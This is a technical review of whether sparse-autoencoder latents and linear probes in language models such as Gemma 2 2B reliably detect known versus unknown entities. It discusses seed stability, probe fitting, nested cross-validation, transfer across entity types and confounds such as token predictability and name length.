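Gemma Scope often has several dictionaries for the same place in the model. For the stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia lists one with 1,048,576 latents as well as the standard one with 16,384. Dictionaries of the same size also differ in sparsity. An average of 82 latents fire on each token in the standard version, compared with 22 in a sparser one on Neuronpedia. Ferrando and colleagues searched the default dictionary for each layer, so their results apply to one setting among many.

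A larger dictionary could easily change which latent the search selects. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) note, in reviewing earlier work, that a general latent in a small SAE may split into several more specific ones in a large SAE. Instead of one latent for known entities, there might be one for known athletes and another for known films. Each might detect its own type very well but would fail the minimum rule. Small dictionaries probably favour the general latents that this search looks for.

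The same review mentions a related problem, absorption, in which a specific latent keeps a general one from firing. For example, a latent for the word "lion" may fire in place of a latent for words beginning with L. Similarly, if an SAE had a latent for Michael Jordan, the known-entity latent might not fire on his name, one of the most famous in the dataset. Greater sparsity might worsen absorption, since the SAE then has fewer latents to describe each token.

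### Retraining with another seed

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. If SAEs recovered a fixed list of the model's features, the seed would hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training two SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. Each had about 32,000 latents and worked on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model.

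They then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of latents met this standard, and 30% did for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

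Some of the latents that did not reappear had a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The latent's closest match under the other seed had a similarity of only 0.10. So a latent with a clear meaning, including an entity latent, may not appear again under a different seed.

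How worrying this is for the entity latents depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93.3% between SAEs with only 15 latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on the residual stream of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, as many as the SAE that contains the unknown-entity latent of Gemma 2 2B. Using decoder similarity alone, with the same cut-off of 0.7, they found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

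Stable latents also fired more often, on 0.44% of tokens on average compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings more than three times as often, while stable latents more often responded to phrases and broad groups of meaning. The entity latents of Gemma 2 2B respond to whole names and fire on 0.5–0.6% of web text, so they look more like the stable kind. This gives some reason to expect that the entity latents would reappear if the SAE were retrained, although Gerasimov and colleagues studied a different model, GPT-2, and used a different type of SAE.

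Even if training with another seed did not reproduce these latents, the distinction between known and unknown entities might remain. The unstable latents in GPT-2 varied from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the residual stream. Another seed could therefore divide the information about familiarity among different latents in Gemma, perhaps with none general enough for the search to select. The index 11898 is specific to one trained dictionary, so any claim about the model has to rest on the latent's direction.

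Gemma Scope alone cannot show whether SAEs trained with different seeds would learn the same directions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised every SAE in the collection with the same seed, so similar latents in neighbouring layers are not independent replications. The Llama Scope result concerns another model, so it cannot answer the question for Gemma. A direct test would retrain the SAEs for the relevant layers of Gemma 2 2B with several seeds and run the search on each. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report consistency between training runs as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity.

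## Fitting a probe and comparing it with the latents

A probe fitted to the same residual-stream vectors and labels doesn't depend on any SAE's seed or size. If it separates known from unknown entities much better than the best latent, the vectors contain information about familiarity that the latent doesn't capture.

### Two ways to compute the direction

The simplest method subtracts the average vector of the unknown entities from that of the known ones:

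$$
d = \frac{1}{N_K}\sum_{i \in K} x_i - \frac{1}{N_U}\sum_{i \in U} x_i
$$

Here $K$ and $U$ are the sets of known and unknown entities, and $N_K$ and $N_U$ are their sizes. Each entity's score is the dot product $d \cdot x$. Some papers, such as *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), rescale $d$ to length 1, which doesn't change the ranking of entities or the AUROC.

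Logistic regression instead searches for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$
\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-t_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2
$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for a known entity and −1 for an unknown one. The first term is large when entities lie on the wrong side of the boundary, and the second, the L2 penalty, keeps the weights small.

The two methods can give quite different directions. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the second varied widely within each class for reasons unrelated to familiarity:

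| Entity | Vector | Score with mean difference (2, 2) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known A | (3, 9) | 24 | 3 |
| Known B | (3, 1) | 8 | 3 |
| Unknown C | (1, 7) | 16 | 1 |
| Unknown D | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |

The class means are (3, 5) and (1, 3), so their difference is (2, 2), which weights both numbers equally. This direction ranks unknown C above known B but gets the other three pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.75. Logistic regression with a light penalty puts nearly all its weight on the first number, giving a direction close to (1, 0) that ranks every pair correctly.

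Unlike the mean difference, the logistic regression direction depends on how much each number varies within a class. With equal numbers of known and unknown entities, increasing the penalty brings the logistic regression direction closer to the mean difference.

### Avoiding inflated scores

Logistic regression overfits easily when there are few entities. In 2,304 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 84 vectors perfectly, even with random labels. An AUROC computed on the entities used for fitting therefore doesn't show whether the probe works on other entities.

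The probe must be tested on entities that were not used to fit it, not just on new prompts. In Ferrando and colleagues' prompts, the name comes before the attribute, so a prompt about a film's director and one about its genre can give exactly the same vector at the entity token. If one prompt were in the fitting set and the other in the test set, the probe would be tested on a vector used to fit it. Che and Li fitted mean-difference directions for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on entities they kept out of the evaluation.

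Layer choice can also inflate the score. A researcher who fits a probe at each of 40 layers and reports the best test result has partly selected for luck. Nested cross-validation prevents this:

1. Divide the entities into, say, five groups and set one aside.
2. Using only the other four, fit probes at every layer and choose the layer and penalty by a second round of cross-validation.
3. Refit the chosen probe on all four groups and score the entities set aside.
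4. Repeat until each group has served as the test set.

Anything else chosen using the labels, including SAE latents, also belongs in step 2. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same principle when setting the penalty for its classifiers, and it repeats the selection of SAE features within every training fold. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) warn in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that trying many SAEs and keeping the one with the best test score could make SAEs appear better than ordinary probes when they are not.

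Brzezinka measured how much layer choice mattered for probes that separated famous from invented Polish athletes. Choosing the layer on half of the names and testing on the other half, over 200 random splits, lowered the AUROC from 0.990–1.000 to 0.977–0.993. The drop was small because famous and invented names are easy to tell apart, and it could be larger for a weaker signal.

A permutation baseline shows what the whole procedure would produce if there were no signal. The researcher shuffles the labels, refits the probe at every layer and records the best result:

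$$
T_b = \max_{\ell}\ \text{AUROC}_{\ell}\left(y^{(b)}\right)
$$

where $y^{(b)}$ is the $b$-th shuffled set of labels. The real probe's score should exceed nearly all of these maxima. With 42 names per class and 1,000 shuffles, the 95th percentile in Brzezinka's four models was 0.72–0.74. A probe that scored 0.70 would look informative next to the usual 0.5, but at least one shuffle in twenty would match it. Part of the reason is that Brzezinka counts an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, since reversing the direction would achieve this.

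The baseline falls as the number of entities grows. For a single detector with no signal, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.063 with 42 entities per class and 0.020 with 400.

### Predicting accuracy from a name

Probes for entity knowledge are older than the entity latents. In June 2024, five months before Ferrando and colleagues reported theirs, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, predicted how accurately a model would answer questions about an entity. They gave the model the sentence "This document describes" followed by a name, and averaged the rescaled vectors at the name's last token over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the network. Their probe, called KEEN, is

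$$
\hat{y}_s = \sigma(\theta \cdot z_s)
$$

where $z_s$ is the averaged vector for entity $s$ and $\theta$ is the learned direction. They trained it to match the share of questions the model answered correctly, so it did not need to discard the entities between known and unknown.

The study used 3,472 entities with an average of 5.3 questions each, split into 65% for training, 15% for development and 20% for testing. Across six models, from GPT-2 XL to models with 13 billion parameters, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.58–0.68 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.25–0.32 for Wikipedia page views. Squaring these correlations shows that the probe accounts for 34–46% of the variation in accuracy and page views account for 6–10%. About five questions per entity give only a rough measure of accuracy, so even a perfect estimate of the model's knowledge would have a correlation below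 1.

Gottesman and Geva then tested whether the probe's score changes when the model's knowledge does. They trained copies of LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs, each about one of 20 entities, and applied the original probe. On average, accuracy on the target entity rose by 0.16 and the probe's score by 0.18. For other entities, accuracy fell but the scores barely changed. In 85 such cases, Gottesman and Geva copied the entity's intermediate vectors past most of the later layers, which brought accuracy back to within 0.01 of its original average. The later layers had stopped the model from producing information it still stored, so at least in these cases, the probe's score tracked what the model stored more closely than what it could recall.

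KEEN gives one number per entity. It might predict that a model will get 55% of its facts about Napoleon right, but not whether the model can name his military academy.

### Real and invented names in Pythia

A probe can also learn to predict whether a name occurred in the training data. Researchers can test this on the Pythia models because they can search the models' training data, the Pile, for any name. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) uses this to compare real and invented names in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

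Srinivas and colleagues took real subjects from eight Wikidata relations in four groups, with 808 to 1,590 samples per group. The relations covered where people were born or died, where companies were founded or had their headquarters, who owned or first aired a product, and what music or sporting position a person played. A language model invented names of similar background, such as Australian-sounding names to replace the cyclist Allan Peiper. To check the names, the researchers sampled 1,000 per relation and counted how often each occurred in the main part of the Pile. Depending on the relation, the median real name occurred 112 to 1,989 times and the median invented name 0 to 2 times.

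They fitted a logistic regression at the last token of each name and averaged the AUROC over five folds. The AUROC was above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. It was lower in smaller models, but above chance even in the smallest. The best layers were just before the middle of the network at every size, near where Ferrando and colleagues found the most general latents in Gemma and Llama.

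The probes did worst on birthplaces and places of death. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that this is because the invented names in this group occurred most often in the Pile. It is hard to invent a plausible person's name that nobody has, and the resulting label errors lower the score. For instance, if one in ten invented names were familiar to the model, a true AUROC of 0.95 would be measured as about 0.905.

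The improvement with model size is harder to interpret. Larger Pythia models were trained on the same text as smaller ones but can store more of it. Their vectors are also wider, with 5,120 numbers in the largest model and 512 in the smallest, so a linear probe has more inputs to use. Like labels based on fame, these labels reflect exposure to a name rather than knowledge of facts.

### A latent and two probes on Qwen3.6-27B

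The most direct comparison is in Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a paper from a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Vicentino looked for the pattern reported by Ferrando and colleagues in Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter reasoning model much larger than the ones they had studied. The task was to separate known from unknown entities across several entity types.

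| Detector | Layer | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single latent | 31 | 0.814 | 0.731–0.898 |
| Logistic probe with L2 penalty | 32 | 0.887 | 0.823–0.941 |
| Difference of means | not given | 0.859 | not given |

The latent's interval lies far above 0.5, so the finding extends to another model family and to a model more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. As in Gemma, the signal was strongest in the middle layers. However, steering with the latent did not change how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge.

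The intervals for the latent and the logistic probe overlap between 0.823 and 0.898, but this does not show that the two are equally good detectors, although Vicentino describes them as statistically indistinguishable. Their scores differ by 0.073. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about −0.03 to 0.18, which is consistent with no advantage or a large one. If both detectors were scored on the same entities, they would probably misclassify many of the same names, which would narrow the interval. With a correlation above about 0.5 between the estimates, the interval would exclude zero. Resampling the entities and calculating the difference each time would show whether it does.

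The intervals are wide, probably because the test was small. The latent's interval has a width typical of a test with about 50 entities per class, whereas Che and Li tested Gemma's two latents on 800 entities. If the bootstrap kept the chosen latent and layer fixed, as is common, the intervals don't account for luck in that choice.

The lower score for the latent fits a broader comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues. They tested probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B across 113 classification tasks, on subjects from front-page headlines to athletes' sports. For each task, they chose among five ordinary methods by validation score, then chose again after adding probes built on SAE latents to the options. The SAE probes won on 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. They also gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced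 or labels were wrong, which is when a ready-made set of concepts ought to help most. Many of these probes combined 128 latents, so a single latent would have even less chance of matching an ordinary probe.

### What a latent adds

The search for a latent in Gemma 2 2B uses labels only to choose one of about 426,000 directions that the sparse autoencoders have already learned, which takes less than 19 bits of information. Fitting a probe uses labels to adjust 2,304 weights. Choosing a latent is therefore much less prone to overfitting the names in the training set.

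A latent is also easy to inspect on other text because it is zero on most tokens. A researcher can run the model on any collection of documents and read the passages where the latent fires. A probe gives a score for every token, but it was fitted only to separate two classes of names, so its score on a comma or a verb has no clear meaning.

Researchers can also make probes easier to interpret, so this advantage is smaller than it seems. Gottesman and Geva built a version of KEEN that uses 50 vocabulary items, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.48–0.64. Items such as "Players", "Senator" and "Movie" raised the predicted accuracy, while word fragments and abbreviations tended to lower it. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find spurious patterns and poor-quality data, then obtained similar results with simpler methods.

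A probe is the better default for a detector that only has to separate known from unknown entities. It is usually at least as accurate as a latent and doesn't require an SAE for the model. A latent is more useful as a hypothesis about which features the model itself represents, provided the same direction also appears in other SAE dictionaries.

A probe's direction is not unique either. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, Galeone and colleagues separated 50 questions about invented entities from 50 about real ones using two directions, one from the difference of means and one from the model's output vocabulary. Both had an AUROC of about 1, but they were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity 0.11). Invented names such as the country "Norlandia" made the test easy. A single SAE latent also fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. Because the difference can be detected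 in several ways, a near-perfect AUROC does not show which direction the model uses.

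## Testing the latents on other kinds of entity

Ferrando and colleagues report that their latents distinguish known from unknown players, films, cities and songs. They selected the latents for this ability, ranking each one by its worst score across the four types. Good results on those types therefore can't show that the latents generalise to others.

A search that uses only players, films and cities could select a latent that does well on those three types but fails on songs. The latent would look like a general detector until someone tested it on songs. Similarly, a search over all four types could select a latent that fails on a fifth.

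Che and Li measured AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745 for the Gemma 2 2B latents on held-out entities, which suggests that the search did not just fit the names in the training set. But the held-out entities were still players, films, cities and songs, so these results don't show whether the latents work on other types of entity.

A stricter test would leave one type $t$ out of the search:

$$
(\ell^*, j^*) = \underset{\ell,\,j}{\arg\max}\ \min_{t' \neq t}\ s^{\text{known},t'}_{\ell,j}
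$$

The researchers would then report this latent's score on type $t$ and repeat the search, leaving out each of the other types in turn. This test would need no new data because Ferrando and colleagues have already labelled all four types.

Latents sometimes fail on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why probes built on SAE latents lost accuracy when the test data differed from the training data. They suspected that some latents tracked accidental features of the training set, so they removed those whose descriptions looked irrelevant to the task. On three tasks, including recognising politicians among historical figures, this recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. At least some of the latents that looked relevant therefore did not work on the new data.

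### Companies, monuments and invented places

Ferrando and colleagues tested the Gemma 2 2B latents on other types of entity. They took 40 sentences written by a language model and marked the tokens on which each latent fired. Twenty sentences mention famous companies, monuments, places and scientists, such as Walmart, the Acropolis, the Galapagos Islands and Charles Darwin. The other twenty mention mostly invented things, such as the "Zanthar civilization", the "Glibberthorn plant" and the bazaars of "Khalindor". Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the latents are highly general.

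This evidence comes from sentences that were not used to select the latents, but they are only illustrations, with no firing rates reported. A count would not give a very precise rate anyway. If a latent fired on 16 of 20 names, the 95% interval for its true rate would run from 56% to 94%.

The two sets also differ in more than familiarity. The famous names appear in plain statements like "Honda is known for its motorcycles and automobiles", while the invented ones appear in fantasy prose about druids, alchemists and lost treasure. A latent that responded to fantasy writing, or to odd spellings like "Xarzith", could produce the same pattern. Some of the supposedly unknown names are well known. The vorpal blade and the Jabberwock come from a poem by Lewis Carroll, and the Philosopher's Stone is in the title of a Harry Potter book. A better test would keep the sentence the same and change only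 the name, for example by replacing Dropbox with an invented company in "Many people use Dropbox for cloud storage."

### Songs released after training

The test on 283 songs labels them as unknown by release date rather than by grading the models' answers. All were released after August 2024, which Ferrando and colleagues give as the models' knowledge cutoff. Songs are not a new entity type, since they were one of the types used in the search for the latents.

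The unknown-entity latent fires on 53% and 55% of the titles in the two Gemma models and on 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. With 283 titles, each rate has a margin of error of up to six percentage points, so the two Gemma rates are about equal, and Llama's is higher by more than noise would explain. But Llama's latent also fires more often on ordinary web text, so it may just fire more readily rather than detect unknown entities better.

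The unknown-entity latent of Gemma 2 2B missed 47% of the new songs. This miss rate seems normal for the latent, given its results on other entities, and not peculiar to new songs. If a detector uses only whether a latent fires, an AUROC of 0.745 corresponds to a separation score of 0.49. A latent with that score must fire on at least 49% of unknown entities, so it could miss up to 51%.

Some of these apparent errors may be correct behavior. If a new song has the same title as an older one that the model knows, the unknown-entity latent should not activate. Other titles may be common words or phrases, which the model is unlikely to treat as unfamiliar.

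The results suggest that an inactive known-entity latent would be a better warning than an active unknown-entity latent. In all three models, the inactive known-entity latent identified more of the new songs.

| Model | Known-entity latent silent | Unknown-entity latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 94% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6% | 76% |

A system that withheld answers whenever the known-entity latent was inactive would also withhold them for some entities the model knows. In Gemma 2 2B, the AUROC of 0.874 suggests that this could happen for up to a quarter of known entities. The test on new songs can't measure how often it happens for songs, because it has no matching set of familiar titles.

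### Four kinds of Polish entity

Brzezinka ran a more systematic test in July 2026, using probes instead of SAE latents. The study covers four chat models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The entities are athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each type has 42 names in each of three groups, which makes 504 prompts per model.

| Group | Description | Examples |
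|---|---|---|
| Famous | Names that the models have probably seen many times | Robert Lewandowski, Warszawa, Adam Mickiewicz, Fryderyk Chopin |
| Obscure | Real names that the models almost certainly can't describe | Lower-league athletes, small villages, minor authors |
| Fabricated | Invented names that follow Polish word patterns | Names like "Roman Lewandowicz" |

For people, the prompt was "Kim jest …? Odpowiedz jednym zdaniem." ("Who is …? Answer in one sentence."). For cities it began with "Czym jest" ("What is"). Brzezinka took the main measurements at the last token of the prompt, several tokens after the entity token, to reduce the influence of unusual spelling.

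Besides fitting a logistic probe at every layer, Brzezinka tested whether the model's activity is more concentrated for familiar names. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in an MLP, its share of the total activity is

$$
p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}
$$

and two standard measures of concentration are

$$
\text{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2 \qquad\qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i
$$

When $n$ neurons share the activity equally, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) is $1/n$ and the entropy $S$ is $\log n$, so a single active neuron gives an IPR of 1 and an entropy of 0. Neither measure uses labels to fit a direction, but Brzezinka used labels to choose the best layer and the better of the two measures.

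Both methods separated famous from fabricated names for every type. The AUROC was 0.95–1.00 for the concentration measures and 0.99–1.00 for the probes, and cities were the easiest type. Each probe was trained on only one type, so the results don't show that the types share a direction.

Brzezinka trained a probe on one type of entity and applied it unchanged to each of the others. With four types, this gives 12 pairs of training and test types for each model. The first results column in the table below shows the mean that Brzezinka reports. The other two are calculated from that mean and the reported gap between pairs in which both types are people and pairs that include cities.

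| Model | All 12 pairs | Between types of people | Pairs with cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.959 | 0.998 | 0.920 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.919 | 0.986 | 0.853 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.931 | 0.996 | 0.867 |

A probe trained only on athletes can therefore rank writers and musicians almost perfectly, so it can't depend on anything specific to sport. But this is a fairly small change of type, because athletes, writers and musicians are all people, their names have the same form, and the prompts about them use the same wording. Cities are a harder test, and transfer to or from them was clearly worse in the three larger models.

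The attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, show much less overlap between types. Brzezinka measured how evenly each head spread its attention over the prompt and ranked the heads by how well this separated famous from fabricated names. In each model, only one or two heads were in the top 20 for all four types. This overlap is small but not due to chance, since independent rankings would share fewer than 0.003 heads on average, even in the smallest model, which has 384 heads. The residual stream seems to carry a signal that works across types, but the heads whose attention best reflects it mostly differ between types.

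### Why cities did worse

The weakest transfers were from cities to people. A probe trained on cities scored 0.637 on athletes in the 7B model and 0.652 on musicians in the 11B model. Unlike the other types, cities are places, and the question about them is worded differently. To separate the effects of these differences, Brzezinka repeated the measurements for cities and writers with a question that works for both, "Co wiesz o …?" ("What do you know about …?").

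| Model | Trained on writers, tested on cities | Trained on cities, tested on writers |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.999 | 0.978 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Bielik 7B | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Bielik 11B | 1.000 | 0.816 |

With the same wording, a probe trained on writers separates famous from fabricated cities almost perfectly, so the different wording explains the earlier drop from writers to cities. The wording must have changed how the vectors of famous and fabricated cities differ, because shifting all the city vectors by the same amount would change every score equally and leave the AUROC as it was.

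In the other direction, a clear gap remains in the larger models even with shared wording. Brzezinka attributes the large drops to the prompt, but that explanation fits transfer into cities better than transfer out of them, where results were worst. The control covers only writers, so the effect of shared wording on transfer from cities to athletes or musicians is unknown.

Brzezinka suggests that the vectors for cities vary less than those for people, so a probe fitted to them is less likely to work on other kinds of entity, but leaves this for later work. Name length is unlikely to explain the gap. Token count helps identify some famous cities in the two smaller models, whose tokenizer encodes several major cities as a single token, but it is uninformative in the two larger models, where the gap is larger.

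Words before a name can affect how the latents activate on its entity token. For example, a prompt that begins "The movie" gives the entity's type before the title starts. A latent that works across types in one style of prompt may do worse in another, so tests on new types should vary the wording too.

In the follow-up with entities graded by popularity, Brzezinka tested the same four entity types in twelve models from four families. Probes separated real from fabricated names in every family. In the two families with extensive Polish training, probe scores also rose with an entity's popularity, with an average rank correlation of 0.28–0.57. The average correlation was at most 0.11 in Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Probes that separate real from fabricated names can therefore measure somewhat different things in different models.

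The Bielik results support a general familiarity signal that works for people and, somewhat less well, for places, but they don't show that a single SAE latent captures it. Ferrando and colleagues report the latents' separation scores only for players, films, cities and songs.

### Other reasons for not knowing

A model may be unable to answer a question because a name is unfamiliar, a maths problem leaves out a number, a passage doesn't contain the requested fact, or nobody knows the answer. If a model represented all of these cases as one general state of ignorance, a probe trained on one kind of question should work on the others.

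*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The researchers used two datasets for each of three reasons a question might be unanswerable: information is missing from a maths problem, information is missing from a passage, or nobody knows the answer. They trained logistic probes at the last token of the prompt and applied them unchanged to the other datasets. In the table, SUM is one of the maths datasets, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue are the two with passages, and SelfAware includes questions like "Did we invent math or discover it?"

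| Transfer | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Between the two maths datasets | 0.77–0.97 |
| Between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue | 0.77–0.90 |
| Between maths and SQuAD 2.0 | 0.38–0.94 |
| Between maths and MuSiQue | 0.17–0.90 |
| From SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes transferred reliably between datasets that shared a reason. Between datasets with different reasons, transfer ranged from very good to worse than guessing, depending on the model and layer. The SelfAware probe scored about 0.995 on its own dataset but was close to guessing on SUM.

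This does not prove that models represent the reasons separately. A simple classifier that uses only the words of the question, without any language model, scores 0.94 on SelfAware, because the dataset's unanswerable questions come from a different source and are worded differently. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the vectors that the words could predict, transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose above 0.65 in three of the six models, reaching 0.80 in one. They therefore make no claim about whether the reasons are separate.

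*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) also reports partial transfer. Directions found using questions about passages reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 71–79% on SelfAware, but only 59–62% on CREPE, a set of online questions that include false assumptions. Both results required a new cut-off for the new dataset. The SelfAware score was 46–57% with the old cut-off, so a cut-off may not transfer even when the direction does.

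None of Kamiński and colleagues' datasets compares familiar names with unfamiliar ones. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, using SAE latents from a chat version of Gemma 2. They selected latents that detected whether a passage from SQuAD answered a question, then tested them on other tasks. One task asked for the age of either a popular actor, such as Gerard Butler, or a person whose name was a random combination of common names, such as "Tania Scott".

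A few of the latents worked fairly well on these names at layer 31, where an ordinary probe trained on the passages did badly. At layer 20, the probe and nearly all the selected latents did badly. But when Heindrich and colleagues searched that layer using the names themselves, they found latents with over 80% accuracy. The model did carry information about the names at layer 20, but in different latents from the ones that best detected missing information in a passage. Combining several latents chosen using the passages worked no better on new tasks than the best single one.

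Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found some overlap between unfamiliar names and questions that nobody can answer. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 at telling questions about invented countries from questions about real ones. A probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. The two sets have almost no vocabulary in common, so shared words probably don't explain the transfer.

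Wagner also tested answerable questions that the model got wrong. A probe trained only on correctly answered and unanswerable questions grouped these wrongly answered questions with the correctly answered ones. It separated them from the unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97–0.98 across five models. A question about an obscure footballer's birthplace has an answer, whether or not the model knows it. A detector of unanswerable questions could therefore miss the ignorance that the unknown-entity latent is supposed to mark.

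Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared directions for fictional names and ambiguous questions in Qwen3-4B. They built pairs of questions that differ in as few words as possible. In one pair, the first question is who wrote "Pride and Prejudice" and the second is who wrote "Starlight Reverie", an invented novel. In another, the first question is when the 2006 film "Casino Royale" came out, and the second omits the year, so it could refer to several films. For each kind of question, they computed a difference-of-means direction from the pairs.

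At the layers where steering worked best, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.163. Random directions in the same model typically had a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the two overlap more than chance would predict, but they are about 81 degrees apart. Steering along one also changed how often the model abstained on the other kind of question.

The direction for fictional names had a slightly higher similarity (0.190) with a direction for harmful requests. A model can refuse a harmful request even if it knows the answer, so the similarity between these directions may reflect declining more than ignorance. Itai and colleagues measured all of them at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply, where a tendency to decline could already be present. The entity token comes earlier, so it is a better place to look for a signal about the name itself.

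## Ruling out simpler explanations

Even at the entity token, a latent could separate known from unknown names without representing anything about the model's knowledge. Well-known names tend to be easier to predict from the preceding words, and they may also be shorter or look more ordinary than obscure ones. A latent that responded to any of these differences could have a high separation score. The evidence on predictability comes from the latents themselves, but most of the other evidence comes from probes and from Brzezinka's measures of how concentrated a model's activity is, so it bears less directly on the latents.

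### Predictable tokens

After "LeBron", the token "James" is easy to predict, whereas the surname of an obscure player usually isn't. A latent might therefore only reflect how much probability the model gave the current token from the preceding text. Ferrando and colleagues call this the token likelihood hypothesis. To test it, they ran all three models on web text from FineWeb and correlated each latent's activation on a token with that token's probability. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last is calculated from them using the formula under the table.

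| Model | Latent | Tokens on which it fires | Correlation | Implied difference in predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Known-entity | 0.6% | 0.067 | 0.9 standard deviations |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unknown-entity | 0.5% | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Known-entity | 0.9% | 0.062 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unknown-entity | 0.9% | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Known-entity | 0.2% | 0.003 | 0.1 |
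| Llama 3.1 8B | Unknown-entity | 2.6% | 0.047 | 0.3 |

Ferrando and colleagues describe these correlations as negligible. They also found no substantial relation with the predictability of the surrounding text or with the model's uncertainty about the next token.

However, a latent that rarely fires can't have a large correlation with anything that varies across all text. If it fires on a share $q$ of tokens, and one records only whether it fires, the correlation is

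$$
r = \sqrt{q(1-q)}\;\frac{\mu_{\text{fires}} - \mu_{\text{silent}}}{\sigma}
$$

where $\mu_{\text{fires}}$ and $\mu_{\text{silent}}$ are the average probabilities of the tokens on which the latent does and doesn't fire, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over all tokens. For $q = 0.005$ the square root is about 0.07. Even if the latent fired only on tokens that were a full standard deviation less predictable than the rest, the correlation would be just −0.07.

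The correlation of 0.067 for the known-entity latent of Gemma 2 2B is not negligible, because it implies that the tokens the latent fires on are about 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the others. This is the direction the hypothesis predicts. The correlations also take into account how strongly the latent activates, and if strength is unrelated to predictability, the true difference is even larger. The latent of Gemma 2 9B shows a similar pattern, but that of Llama 3.1 8B doesn't.

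The unknown-entity latents fit the hypothesis less well. Their correlations should be negative but are zero or slightly positive in all three models. Ferrando and colleagues report that these latents have a modest tendency to fire on less predictable tokens. The two findings can both be true if, among the tokens on which the latents fire, the strongest activations fall on the more predictable ones.

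Predictability alone can't explain even the known-entity latent, because highly predictable tokens are common and the latent is inactive on nearly all of them. But a latent could still activate only on names that are predictable. A correlation over all tokens would obscure this pattern, because most of web text is ordinary words, punctuation and word endings.

A test within names would be stronger. A researcher could record the probability of the last token of every entity in the Wikidata dataset and measure how well it alone separates known from unknown entities. They could then compare known and unknown entities whose last tokens were about equally predictable. If the latent still separated them, predictability would not be the reason. "12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men" may be such a pair, since "Men" is probably also quite likely after "20 Angry", but a convincing result would need hundreds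 of such pairs.

### Long and unusual names

Tokenizers tend to split rare words into more pieces, so a signal that seems to track familiarity may partly reflect token count. Brzezinka measured this for the names of Polish athletes. With the tokenizer of the two smaller Bielik models, famous names averaged 3.19 tokens and invented ones 3.90. Ranking the names by token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.681 with that tokenizer and 0.612 with the one used by the two larger models.

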